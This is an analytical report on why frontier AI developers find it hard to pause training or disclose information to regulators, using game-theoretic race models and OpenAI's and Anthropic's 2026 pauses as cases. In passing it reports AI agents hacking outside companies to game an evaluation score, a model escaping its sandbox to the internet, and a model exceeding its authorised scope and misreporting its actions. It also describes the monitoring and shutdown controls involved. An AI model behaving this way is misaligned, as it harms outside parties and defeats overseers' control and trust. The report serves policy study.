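# Training pauses and disclosure to regulators: what holds frontier AI developers back and what could make cooperation workable

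## What developers are asked to do, and why doing it alone is costly

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all compete at this level. Governments, researchers and many of these developers' own employees want the developers to do two things that can hurt their business. One is to pause training, which means deliberately stopping or delaying some or all of a model's training for safety or security reasons. The other is to disclose to a government what they have built, how they tested it and what went wrong, including details they would rather keep private.

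Companies have done some of this already. OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026, and Anthropic pledged to pause under certain conditions and accepted a six-week delay. But in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down by itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026).

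### Where a developer can stop

Developers build a model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pre-training, in which thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model learns from a very large body of text, code and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the developer gives the model tasks such as fixing a faulty program, scores its attempts, and adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. One pre-trained model can go through many RL runs. The company's own staff then start using the model, partly to build the next one. The last stage is release to customers, often well after internal use begins.

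A developer can hold back at any of these four points, and what the pause achieves depends on which one it chooses. Delaying the start of pre-training keeps a riskier model from existing, but the developer must then decide with little evidence, because nobody can test an untrained model. The developer gives up less by stopping an RL run, because it can save a copy of the half-trained model, study what has gone wrong and resume from that copy later.

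Limits on internal use matter more than they did a few years ago, because models now do much of the work of AI research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. Taking a strong model away from staff therefore slows work on the next model too. Delaying a release reduces sales but doesn't slow research, and it doesn't prevent harm that begins inside the company. For example, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that, with no customer involved, its AI agents (models that act over many steps without supervision) had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation.

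People use "pause" for all of these, and "pacing" for something milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains that pacing means companies take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. It does not mean halting training.

### What regulators want to know

Sensitive information is any non-public detail whose release could help a company's rivals, its attackers or the people suing it. Four kinds matter most here: training methods, including how much computing power and which data went into a model; security gaps, such as weak protection for the files that make up a trained model; results of tests for dangerous abilities; and incident logs. Rivals could use the training methods, and thieves could exploit the security gaps. Attackers could use test results to decide which model is worth trying, and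 people suing the company could use an incident log to show that it knew of a problem months before it acted.

How much disclosure harms a developer depends on who receives the information. Publication gives it to everyone at once. Sharing it privately with a rival lets the rival copy the useful parts, and also carries a legal risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists sharing competitively sensitive information among the dealings that could draw antitrust scrutiny, but also recommends that laboratories tell each other about incidents and near-misses so that nobody repeats them.

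A developer deciding what to tell a regulator worries both that the regulator will act on the information and that the information will spread further. Unlike a rival, a regulator can fine the company, restrict a model or press for new rules, depending on the law. A regulator doesn't sell a competing model and can promise confidentiality, but confidentiality can fail through a hack, a court order, a public-records request or an official who later takes a job with a competitor.

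### What acting alone costs

A company that pauses training still pays for chips, electricity and salaries, but its greater loss is the progress it forgoes, because it can put the chips to other uses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) divides a laboratory's computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research, all of which run on the same chips. In Gan's illustrative figures, a laboratory at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. A pause would free that half for customers or safety work.

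That progress matters because it affects who leads. Gan models a leading country that stops while a follower, six months behind, keeps going. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original gap, because 81% of its progress at the start comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. These figures describe a hypothetical scenario and are not estimates of real catch-up times. But competing American laboratories look more like the pair with equal computing power, which suggests that a company that paused alone for several months could lose first place, while one that paused for a few weeks would lose only part of its lead.

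The value of being first is uncertain. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the first company in a market can lock in customers and collect scarce talent and hardware, but that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Where the latecomer's advantages are larger, a developer loses little by pausing. They did not predict which advantages would be larger, and analysed the pessimistic case, in which the leader's are.

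Investors are less patient than that. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a critical reply to Amodei, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. A company in that position would have to explain a pause to prospective shareholders. The effect would reach well beyond that company, because Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

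Disclosure carries different risks. Trade secrets can leak, plaintiffs can use a frank internal report as evidence, and an admission can prompt new restrictions on the company. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), state lawmakers cited recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies as a "warning shot to us all". Any new rules prompted by such reports would bind every developer, but the one that disclosed the incident would also suffer damage to its reputation. A developer that kept quiet about a similar incident would avoid that damage, at least until someone found out.

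### Why both developers keep training

A small example shows how these costs combine. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause for a year. The numbers are invented and represent arbitrary units of profit. A developer earns 10 if both make the same choice, 14 if it continues while the other pauses, and 4 if it pauses while the other continues. An accident would hurt both developers, whoever caused it, because they would lose trust and face harsh new rules. Each developer's expected loss from an accident is 1 if both pause, 4 if only one continues, and 5 if both continue. Each developer's payoff is its earnings minus this expected loss.

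| Invented payoffs | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| A continues | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If A expects B to pause, A gets 10 by continuing and 9 by pausing. If A expects B to continue, A gets 5 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore continues either way. B reasons the same way, so each gets 5, although each would have gotten 9 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to pause does not help, because a promise does not change the numbers in the table.

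Suppose a regulator fines any developer that trains during the pause. Each developer's decision then depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A fine of 4 with an even chance of detection is an expected penalty of 2. Continuing while the other developer pauses now brings 8, less than the 9 from pausing. But if the other developer continues, continuing brings 3 and pausing still brings nothing. Joint pausing is now stable, but so is joint racing, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Pausing becomes the better choice regardless of what the other developer does only when the expected penalty exceeds 5.

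Verification can work with no fine at all. Suppose each developer can check on the other and resumes training as soon as it finds cheating, and suppose the payoffs build up evenly over the year. A cheat who goes undetected for a fraction *d* of the year collects 10*d* + 5(1 − *d*), which is 5 + 5*d*. That stays below 9 as long as *d* is under 0.8, so an inspector who finds the cheating within about nine and a half months removes the temptation. (The sum flatters verification a little, since it ignores any head start the cheat keeps afterwards.)

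### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues put this choice in general form. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will pause. A should pause if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *a* is A's payoff if both pause, *b* if A pauses alone, *c* if A continues alone and *d* if both continue. With the invented payoffs and no penalty, this works out to *p* > 1.25. No probability is that high, so no amount of trust would be enough. An expected penalty of 2 brings the threshold down to 0.75, and a penalty of 3 brings it to 0.5. Penalties and trust can stand in for each other, up to a point.

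The five conditions that favour cooperation follow from the terms of the inequality:

- High trust: each developer is more confident that the other will pause (*p* rises).
- Shared upside: a joint pause is worth more to each of them (*a* rises).
- Low exposure: a developer that pauses alone loses less by it (*b* rises).
- Low advantage: continuing while the other pauses brings less (*c* falls).
- Shared downside: racing together is worth less to both (*d* falls).

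Cooperation is harder when the two leading developers are close together, because a small betrayal is then enough to take the lead. Askell and colleagues also argue that drug companies, despite strong reasons to hurry, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the seller, which lowers *c* and *d*. Self-regulation has a more mixed record. They contrast Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary programme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects nuclear plants and generally has the better reputation. They think this is probably because a government regulator backs the institute and can impose real sanctions.

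Their idea of cooperation, which is narrower than a pause, is that companies keep up an acceptable level of spending on safety while competing in everything else. In a joint pause, rivals would stop developing products, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prohibit such an agreement outright.

### When rivals know too much

Trust depends on what each company can see of the others, but there is a reason to doubt that more transparency would help. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its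 score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

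Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety to that level (up to complete safety) before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to try to overtake. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.2 raises that chance to 80%.

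Armstrong and colleagues compare this with a race in which each team knows only its own capability, and with one in which no team knows even that. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
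| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. When capability counts for a lot (a high *μ*), teams that know their rivals' strength are riskier than teams that know only their own. The last row is an exception, because open information is safer than private information when enmity and *μ* are both low. A team that knows only its own strength cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When everyone's strength is public, a near tie is enough to make the leader reckless, however strong both teams are.

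The model does not include a regulator, but its logic suggests that the result is no argument against reporting to one in confidence. The damage comes from the leader knowing that a rival is close behind, and rivals learn nothing from a confidential report to a government. The result would count against such reporting if the information leaked, or if officials revealed it through their actions, for instance by opening a conspicuous review of one company's unreleased AI model.

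The model also supports an argument for a regulator. In all three versions of the race, the most capable team wins, so cutting corners on safety doesn't change the teams' ranking and only makes disaster more likely. If a regulator could see each team's safety level and hold every team to the maximum, the same team would win with no risk of disaster in the model. Armstrong and colleagues don't make this argument explicitly, but they come close when they suggest agreements that would let teams escape the race to the bottom. They concede in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need.

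Later work has narrowed the finding. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let chance affect who wins, instead of assuming that the highest score always does. How much a lead improves the odds depends on what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and a 99% chance at 10. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less intensely, and this benefit outweighs the harm done when rivals learn that they are close.

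*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite of the 2013 conclusion. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. Disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a rate *β* with its rival's. If the danger of racing, expressed as a single number, is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms that are level with safety research cannot keep to a safe pace permanently. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is not stable. Between these cutoffs, the firms could either keep to a safe pace or race permanently. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, making restraint easier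 to sustain.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If *g* is one half and a firm can keep its internal models secret for six months, racing for that time gains it a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which it keeps after its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of danger, firms keep to a shared slow pace only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company.

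The results differ because the firms can use the information differently. Teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level once, so news of a close rival can only tempt them to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch and respond to each other, so news of a rival's progress lets them punish cheating, and the prospect of punishment deters it. Showing rivals each other's progress is therefore most useful when there is already a bargain to enforce, since without one the leader may simply learn how much safety to give up.

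### What the models assume

In all of these models, developers are calculating players who know what each outcome is worth to them. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit in order to study a worst case. They do not find this assumption plausible, because the people who run and staff a company also care whether its products hurt anyone. They acknowledge that, unlike the companies in their model, real ones can be partly careful, neglect safety unintentionally, and disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. They also think that a single-round game is too pessimistic, because companies that meet repeatedly can build trust and retaliate.

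*Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models AI development as a race with a finish line and one winner, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be an endless race in which companies compete to stay ahead. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 does not fit the 2013 model well either, since it happened during testing, before anyone had won.

The argument depends most on the assumption that both developers would prefer a joint pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows that this depends on the level of risk. In each round of the experiment's game, two reckless players earn 2 each and two careful players earn only 1 each, so there is no dilemma. One appears once risk accumulates over the whole race. Two players who are always careful expect a total of 59 each, while two who are always reckless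 expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual care therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the risk of disaster is above roughly 13%. Executives who believe the risk is 2% have no reason to want a joint pause, and verification will not change their minds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the payoffs from the other direction, arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest because its rewards may be smaller than they look and because it makes opponents more likely to race.

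### The open letter of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the best-known call for a pause, an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training their largest systems for six months. More than 30,000 people had signed it by September, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (The Guardian, 2023), but no laboratory paused.

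Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told the newspaper that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and that their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Felstead similarly argues that the letter failed because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow. The letter included no way to check compliance and no penalty for ignoring it, so even a company that fully agreed with it had the same incentives as before.

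Amodei gives a different reason. Slowing down made little sense in 2023, Amodei writes, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone much or act on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about how to control models that could. Of the five conditions, Tegmark and Felstead point to a lack of trust, and Amodei to the lack of a shared upside. By September 2026, Amodei thought a pause would offer that upside, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and another year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

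## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI twice decided on its own to stop part of its training in the summer and autumn of 2026, once for two weeks and once for 11 days. In the game with the invented payoffs, neither developer would pause alone, so these two pauses can show how far a company will go without a deal with its rivals, and what it gives up. The earlier pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

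### August: Astra and the two-week pause

The first pause began with repairs after OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20, the company shut down a software service that its training runs depended on. According to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), it soon restored the service with tighter restrictions, but the computing power going into RL fell sharply while teams adapted. Around this time OpenAI also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It has linked this stop to the July hack of Hugging Face and other companies but has given no exact dates, so much of the "August" pause may have fallen in July.

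A second reason to slow down came from Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release and that had no part in the hack. On the night of August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability in Astra. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). A model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

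OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that fell short of its new security requirements, and it monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, had told a security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

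OpenAI gave the fullest account of the pause on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause had ended by then, but the company's largest planned RL run was still on hold while researchers gathered evidence from smaller runs. Many other jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity were also waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, so the work the pause was meant to help would lose the least time.

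OpenAI resumed the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, on August 28. It disclosed this four days later, on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), where it also confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, its highest danger rating, and announced that it would release the model soon. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Customers began to get access to the model, now named GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.

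### What OpenAI's own rules required

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and when work must stop. OpenAI published its first in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated April 15, 2025 and still appears to be the latest. OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

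The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical, in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

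Taken literally, that halt ends when OpenAI has written the standards down, which could be well before it meets them. Other passages also require safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development. But OpenAI itself judges whether they do. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

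In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It had not done so by August 2026, so it was drawing up the Critical standard when it already had Astra. On a strict reading of the framework, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on August 7 until the standard existed. It can also be argued that OpenAI complied, because it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, only that it might be, and the framework requires a developer to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. The new controls that OpenAI announced the same day could also count as the missing standard. The text supports both readings, which is a weakness in a rule meant to determine when a company must stop.

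The framework also allows an exception if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that field. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support this.

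The clause lowers OpenAI's exposure (it raises *b* in Askell and colleagues' inequality), since the company need not stay fully bound while a reckless competitor takes the market. A company that can limit its losses this way may be more willing to make the promise. But rivals will trust the commitment less, because they now know that it depends on their actions and on how OpenAI interprets them. The clause would also be hard to use honestly. Anyone can see that a competitor has released a powerful model, but "rigorously" confirming what safeguards the competitor has internally, or what it is training in private, would require inspections that developers do not yet allow one another. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its statements of August 7, August 18 or September 1.

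### September: a broader stop

On September 20, an internal research model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be cut off from it, and connected to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system that OpenAI had expanded in August raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff did not halt the run by hand until two and a half hours later. Under the August procedures, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

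OpenAI's response went further than in August. It suspended training and evaluations and stopped running its most capable models with tools. It also permanently abandoned the run in question and planned to retrain that model from scratch with better alignment. It announced the pause several days after the escape, along with other cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Newsday, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

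OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It did not announce this until October 23. By then it had resumed both reinforcement learning and its staff's use of the most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

OpenAI has resumed training its frontier models, but without internet access. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, explains why in *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026). After the July hack, OpenAI closed many of the routes to the internet but kept a few for routine purposes. It then used a large amount of computing power to run agents that looked for holes in the remaining routes, and they found some in nearly every service. OpenAI has patched these holes and intends to keep training offline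 until it thinks its safeguards are good enough, but it has set no date for restoring access.

The escape came about three weeks after the large run had restarted under the August safeguards, so two weeks had not been enough to make the environment secure. The pause did contribute to safer model behavior, though. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the July hack, with tempting targets placed around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the hack, went after those targets in 56% of runs when it had no production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in a set of attempts to trick it, against 59% for Sol. Alignment work that began long before the summer also contributed to these results, and OpenAI has not separated its effects from those of the pause.

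### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, with training still stopped, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due for release in October and promised to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope a user had authorised and the other whether it truthfully reported what it did during a task. Jain said the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

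Accounts differ on how final the decision was. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, called it a delay, but Ray (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model.

Withholding a release slows a company's research less than pausing training does, and outsiders can confirm it far more easily because they can see whether the product is released. OpenAI also had more specific evidence for this decision than it had in August, when it acted on a danger it could not rule out. This time, the finished model performed measurably worse than the one already on sale.

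Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the choice but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The same objection applies with more force to the training pauses. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and the framework gave no outsider the power to overrule it if it had decided the other way. The company also had something to gain from looking careful that week, because its annual developer conference and a White House meeting of AI executives were both on the following day.

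### What actually stopped

| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI stopped | RL on the latest models meant for release (two weeks); the largest planned RL run (until August 28); Astra work below the new security standard | Training, evaluations and tool use with the most capable models (11 days) |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, work on products | Product releases, including GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
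| When the public learned of it | August 7 and 18 | Several days after the start; three weeks after the restart |

Neither pause halted all of OpenAI's work. The company's August statements concern reinforcement learning and do not mention any halt to pre-training. The September pause covered more kinds of work but applied only to the most capable models. By Gangwar's dates, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week after the escape, while all training of its most capable models was apparently paused.

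OpenAI has been unusually frank about where the computing power went. It reported that in the week after August 7, the number of GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing in AI) assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the other models had about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra-class models beforehand (0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*, where *A* is the initial number for Astra-class models and *B* the initial number for the others). Astra's share of this RL work therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total number of GPUs fell by only about 2%.

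OpenAI acknowledges that researchers had found other uses for the chips. It writes that computing power stays "valuable and flexible" when new controls arrive and will flow to other research. This is close to what Gan's division of a laboratory's computing power would suggest, except that the freed chips went largely to other models rather than to safety work or customers. The figures are less damning than they look, because RL had already dropped sharply after July 20, so the total held steady at a reduced level. Also, most of the Astra-class work in the weeks before August 7 had consisted of testing the new safeguards.

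The substitution also helps explain why OpenAI was willing to act alone. In the invented game, a developer that pauses alone gives up a year of progress and ends with nothing. OpenAI gave up a few weeks of progress on some models and kept using its chips on others. It had little choice about part of the July shutdown, because continuing to train on compromised systems would have risked another hack, followed by lawsuits and angry regulators. A company in that position can pause out of self-interest, whatever its rivals do. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what a developer would do if the danger fell mainly on other people or the pause had to last a year.

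### Who could check

Almost everything the public knows about the pauses comes from OpenAI, which chose what to measure and when to publish it. Its GPU figures cover only RL workloads that it selected and describe a shift between models in a single week, so they cannot establish whether the two-week stop was complete or when it began. There is no sign that the figures are false, and they are unflattering enough that a company trying to exaggerate its sacrifice would be unlikely to have published them. But a rival deciding whether to match the pause would have needed more evidence.

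Outsiders could see little beyond whether OpenAI released products. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, but until October 23 anyone relying on its announcements would have thought that training was still paused. A competitor that had halted its own training in response would have lost three weeks of training because of the misunderstanding. A company could also announce a pause and secretly keep training for a similar time before anyone outside noticed.

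OpenAI promised in August to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing Astra, and to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. Such tests measure what a model can do, but checking a pause requires seeing which jobs are running on which chips, using records that the company cannot edit afterwards.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had required "substantial engineering work" and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. The only outside estimate covers the investigation of the July hack, not the pauses. Experts told Fortune in early August that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power for that investigation, excluding salaries and idle hardware.

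OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large variations between workloads. In RL, some chips do inference, which means running the model on tasks to produce output, while others use the scores to adjust the model. The 20% applies only to the first group, so Forlini's report of a 20% burden on "aspects of training" is easy to misread as 20% of all training compute.

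OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Suppose that an RL run uses exactly 100,000 GPUs, that 60,000 of them (an invented figure) run the model on tasks, and that the monitors watch all of this activity. Monitoring would then need 20% of 60,000, or 12,000 extra GPUs, which adds 12% to the size of the run. Over 30 days, the extra GPUs would use 8.64 million GPU-hours and, at an assumed price of $2 an hour, cost about $17 million, slightly more than the top estimate for the entire July investigation.

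If OpenAI has no spare chips, the same 100,000 GPUs must do both the training and the monitoring, so a run that would have taken 30 days takes 33.6. On these assumptions, a developer that trained this way all year would lose about 39 days of work to the permanent safeguards, compared with roughly 25 days for the two pauses that led to them. The lost time grows with every additional run, which gives a competitor that skips the safeguards a steady advantage. A regulator could remove that advantage by requiring the same monitoring of every developer, whereas a single pause is over before a rule could take effect.

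Other losses are harder to estimate. OpenAI discarded the training run that had reached the internet in September, losing whatever it had spent on it. It also gave up the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had already paid to train. Training without internet access may also make it harder to teach agents the web-based work that customers want from them.

### Did OpenAI lose ground?

OpenAI later said that it had slowed down "at a real competitive cost". Release dates and rankings give mixed evidence of whether slowing down hurt its competitive position.

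GPT-6 Astra appeared less than a week after the large RL run resumed, and OpenAI said that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted that it cost the same to use as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and seemed to beat Fable on most of the benchmarks that OpenAI reported. With a claim to the best model, OpenAI had not obviously fallen behind after the pause. But Semafor also described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) suggested that its releases had become less frequent than its rivals'. By the end of the same month, however, Gangwar wrote that OpenAI had been launching models "at breakneck speed".

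OpenAI's releases appear to have slowed in the autumn. The company released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in late September but never released the model planned for October. By November 23, it was bringing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to ordinary conversations in ChatGPT, according to MacRumors (2026). On this record, OpenAI skipped one planned release and was shipping its successors within two months.

None of this can settle how far the pauses set OpenAI back. Training and testing take months, so OpenAI's September models relied mostly on work done before July, and any harm from losing two weeks might not show until 2027. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have released without the pauses. Rivals also had problems in those months, which could hide a loss or make it look smaller, and a ranking can change because one competitor finished a model that week. It would help to compare the planned and actual dates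 of each run and release, but those figures are internal. The public can make even a rough comparison only for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld because of how it behaved in tests, not because the pauses had left it unfinished.

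## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its six-week delay

OpenAI stopped training after its agents hacked other companies and again after a model got onto the internet, so part of each pause was spent on repairs. Anthropic had no such reason in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Its delay is closer than OpenAI's pauses to the choice in the invented game, where one developer gives up progress while the other continues. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind, regardless of what its rivals did.

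### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. No company had issued this kind of safety framework before, and 11 others have since done so, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required security measures for storing a model and precautions for letting people use it. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. Scaling meant making models more capable, with more computing power or better algorithms. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's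 interest in such policies, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Whether the promise applied depended on tests. Anthropic would test a model for next-level abilities every three months and each time its effective compute grew fourfold (effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power). The tests were meant to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger began, so a model that just missed triggering them in one round could reach at most two thirds of the danger point before the next.

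If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and analyse the risk. If the test proved overcautious, Anthropic could resume after writing a better one. Otherwise it had to define the next safety level and put the required security in place before training further. If the model had already gone past that level, Anthropic had to lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

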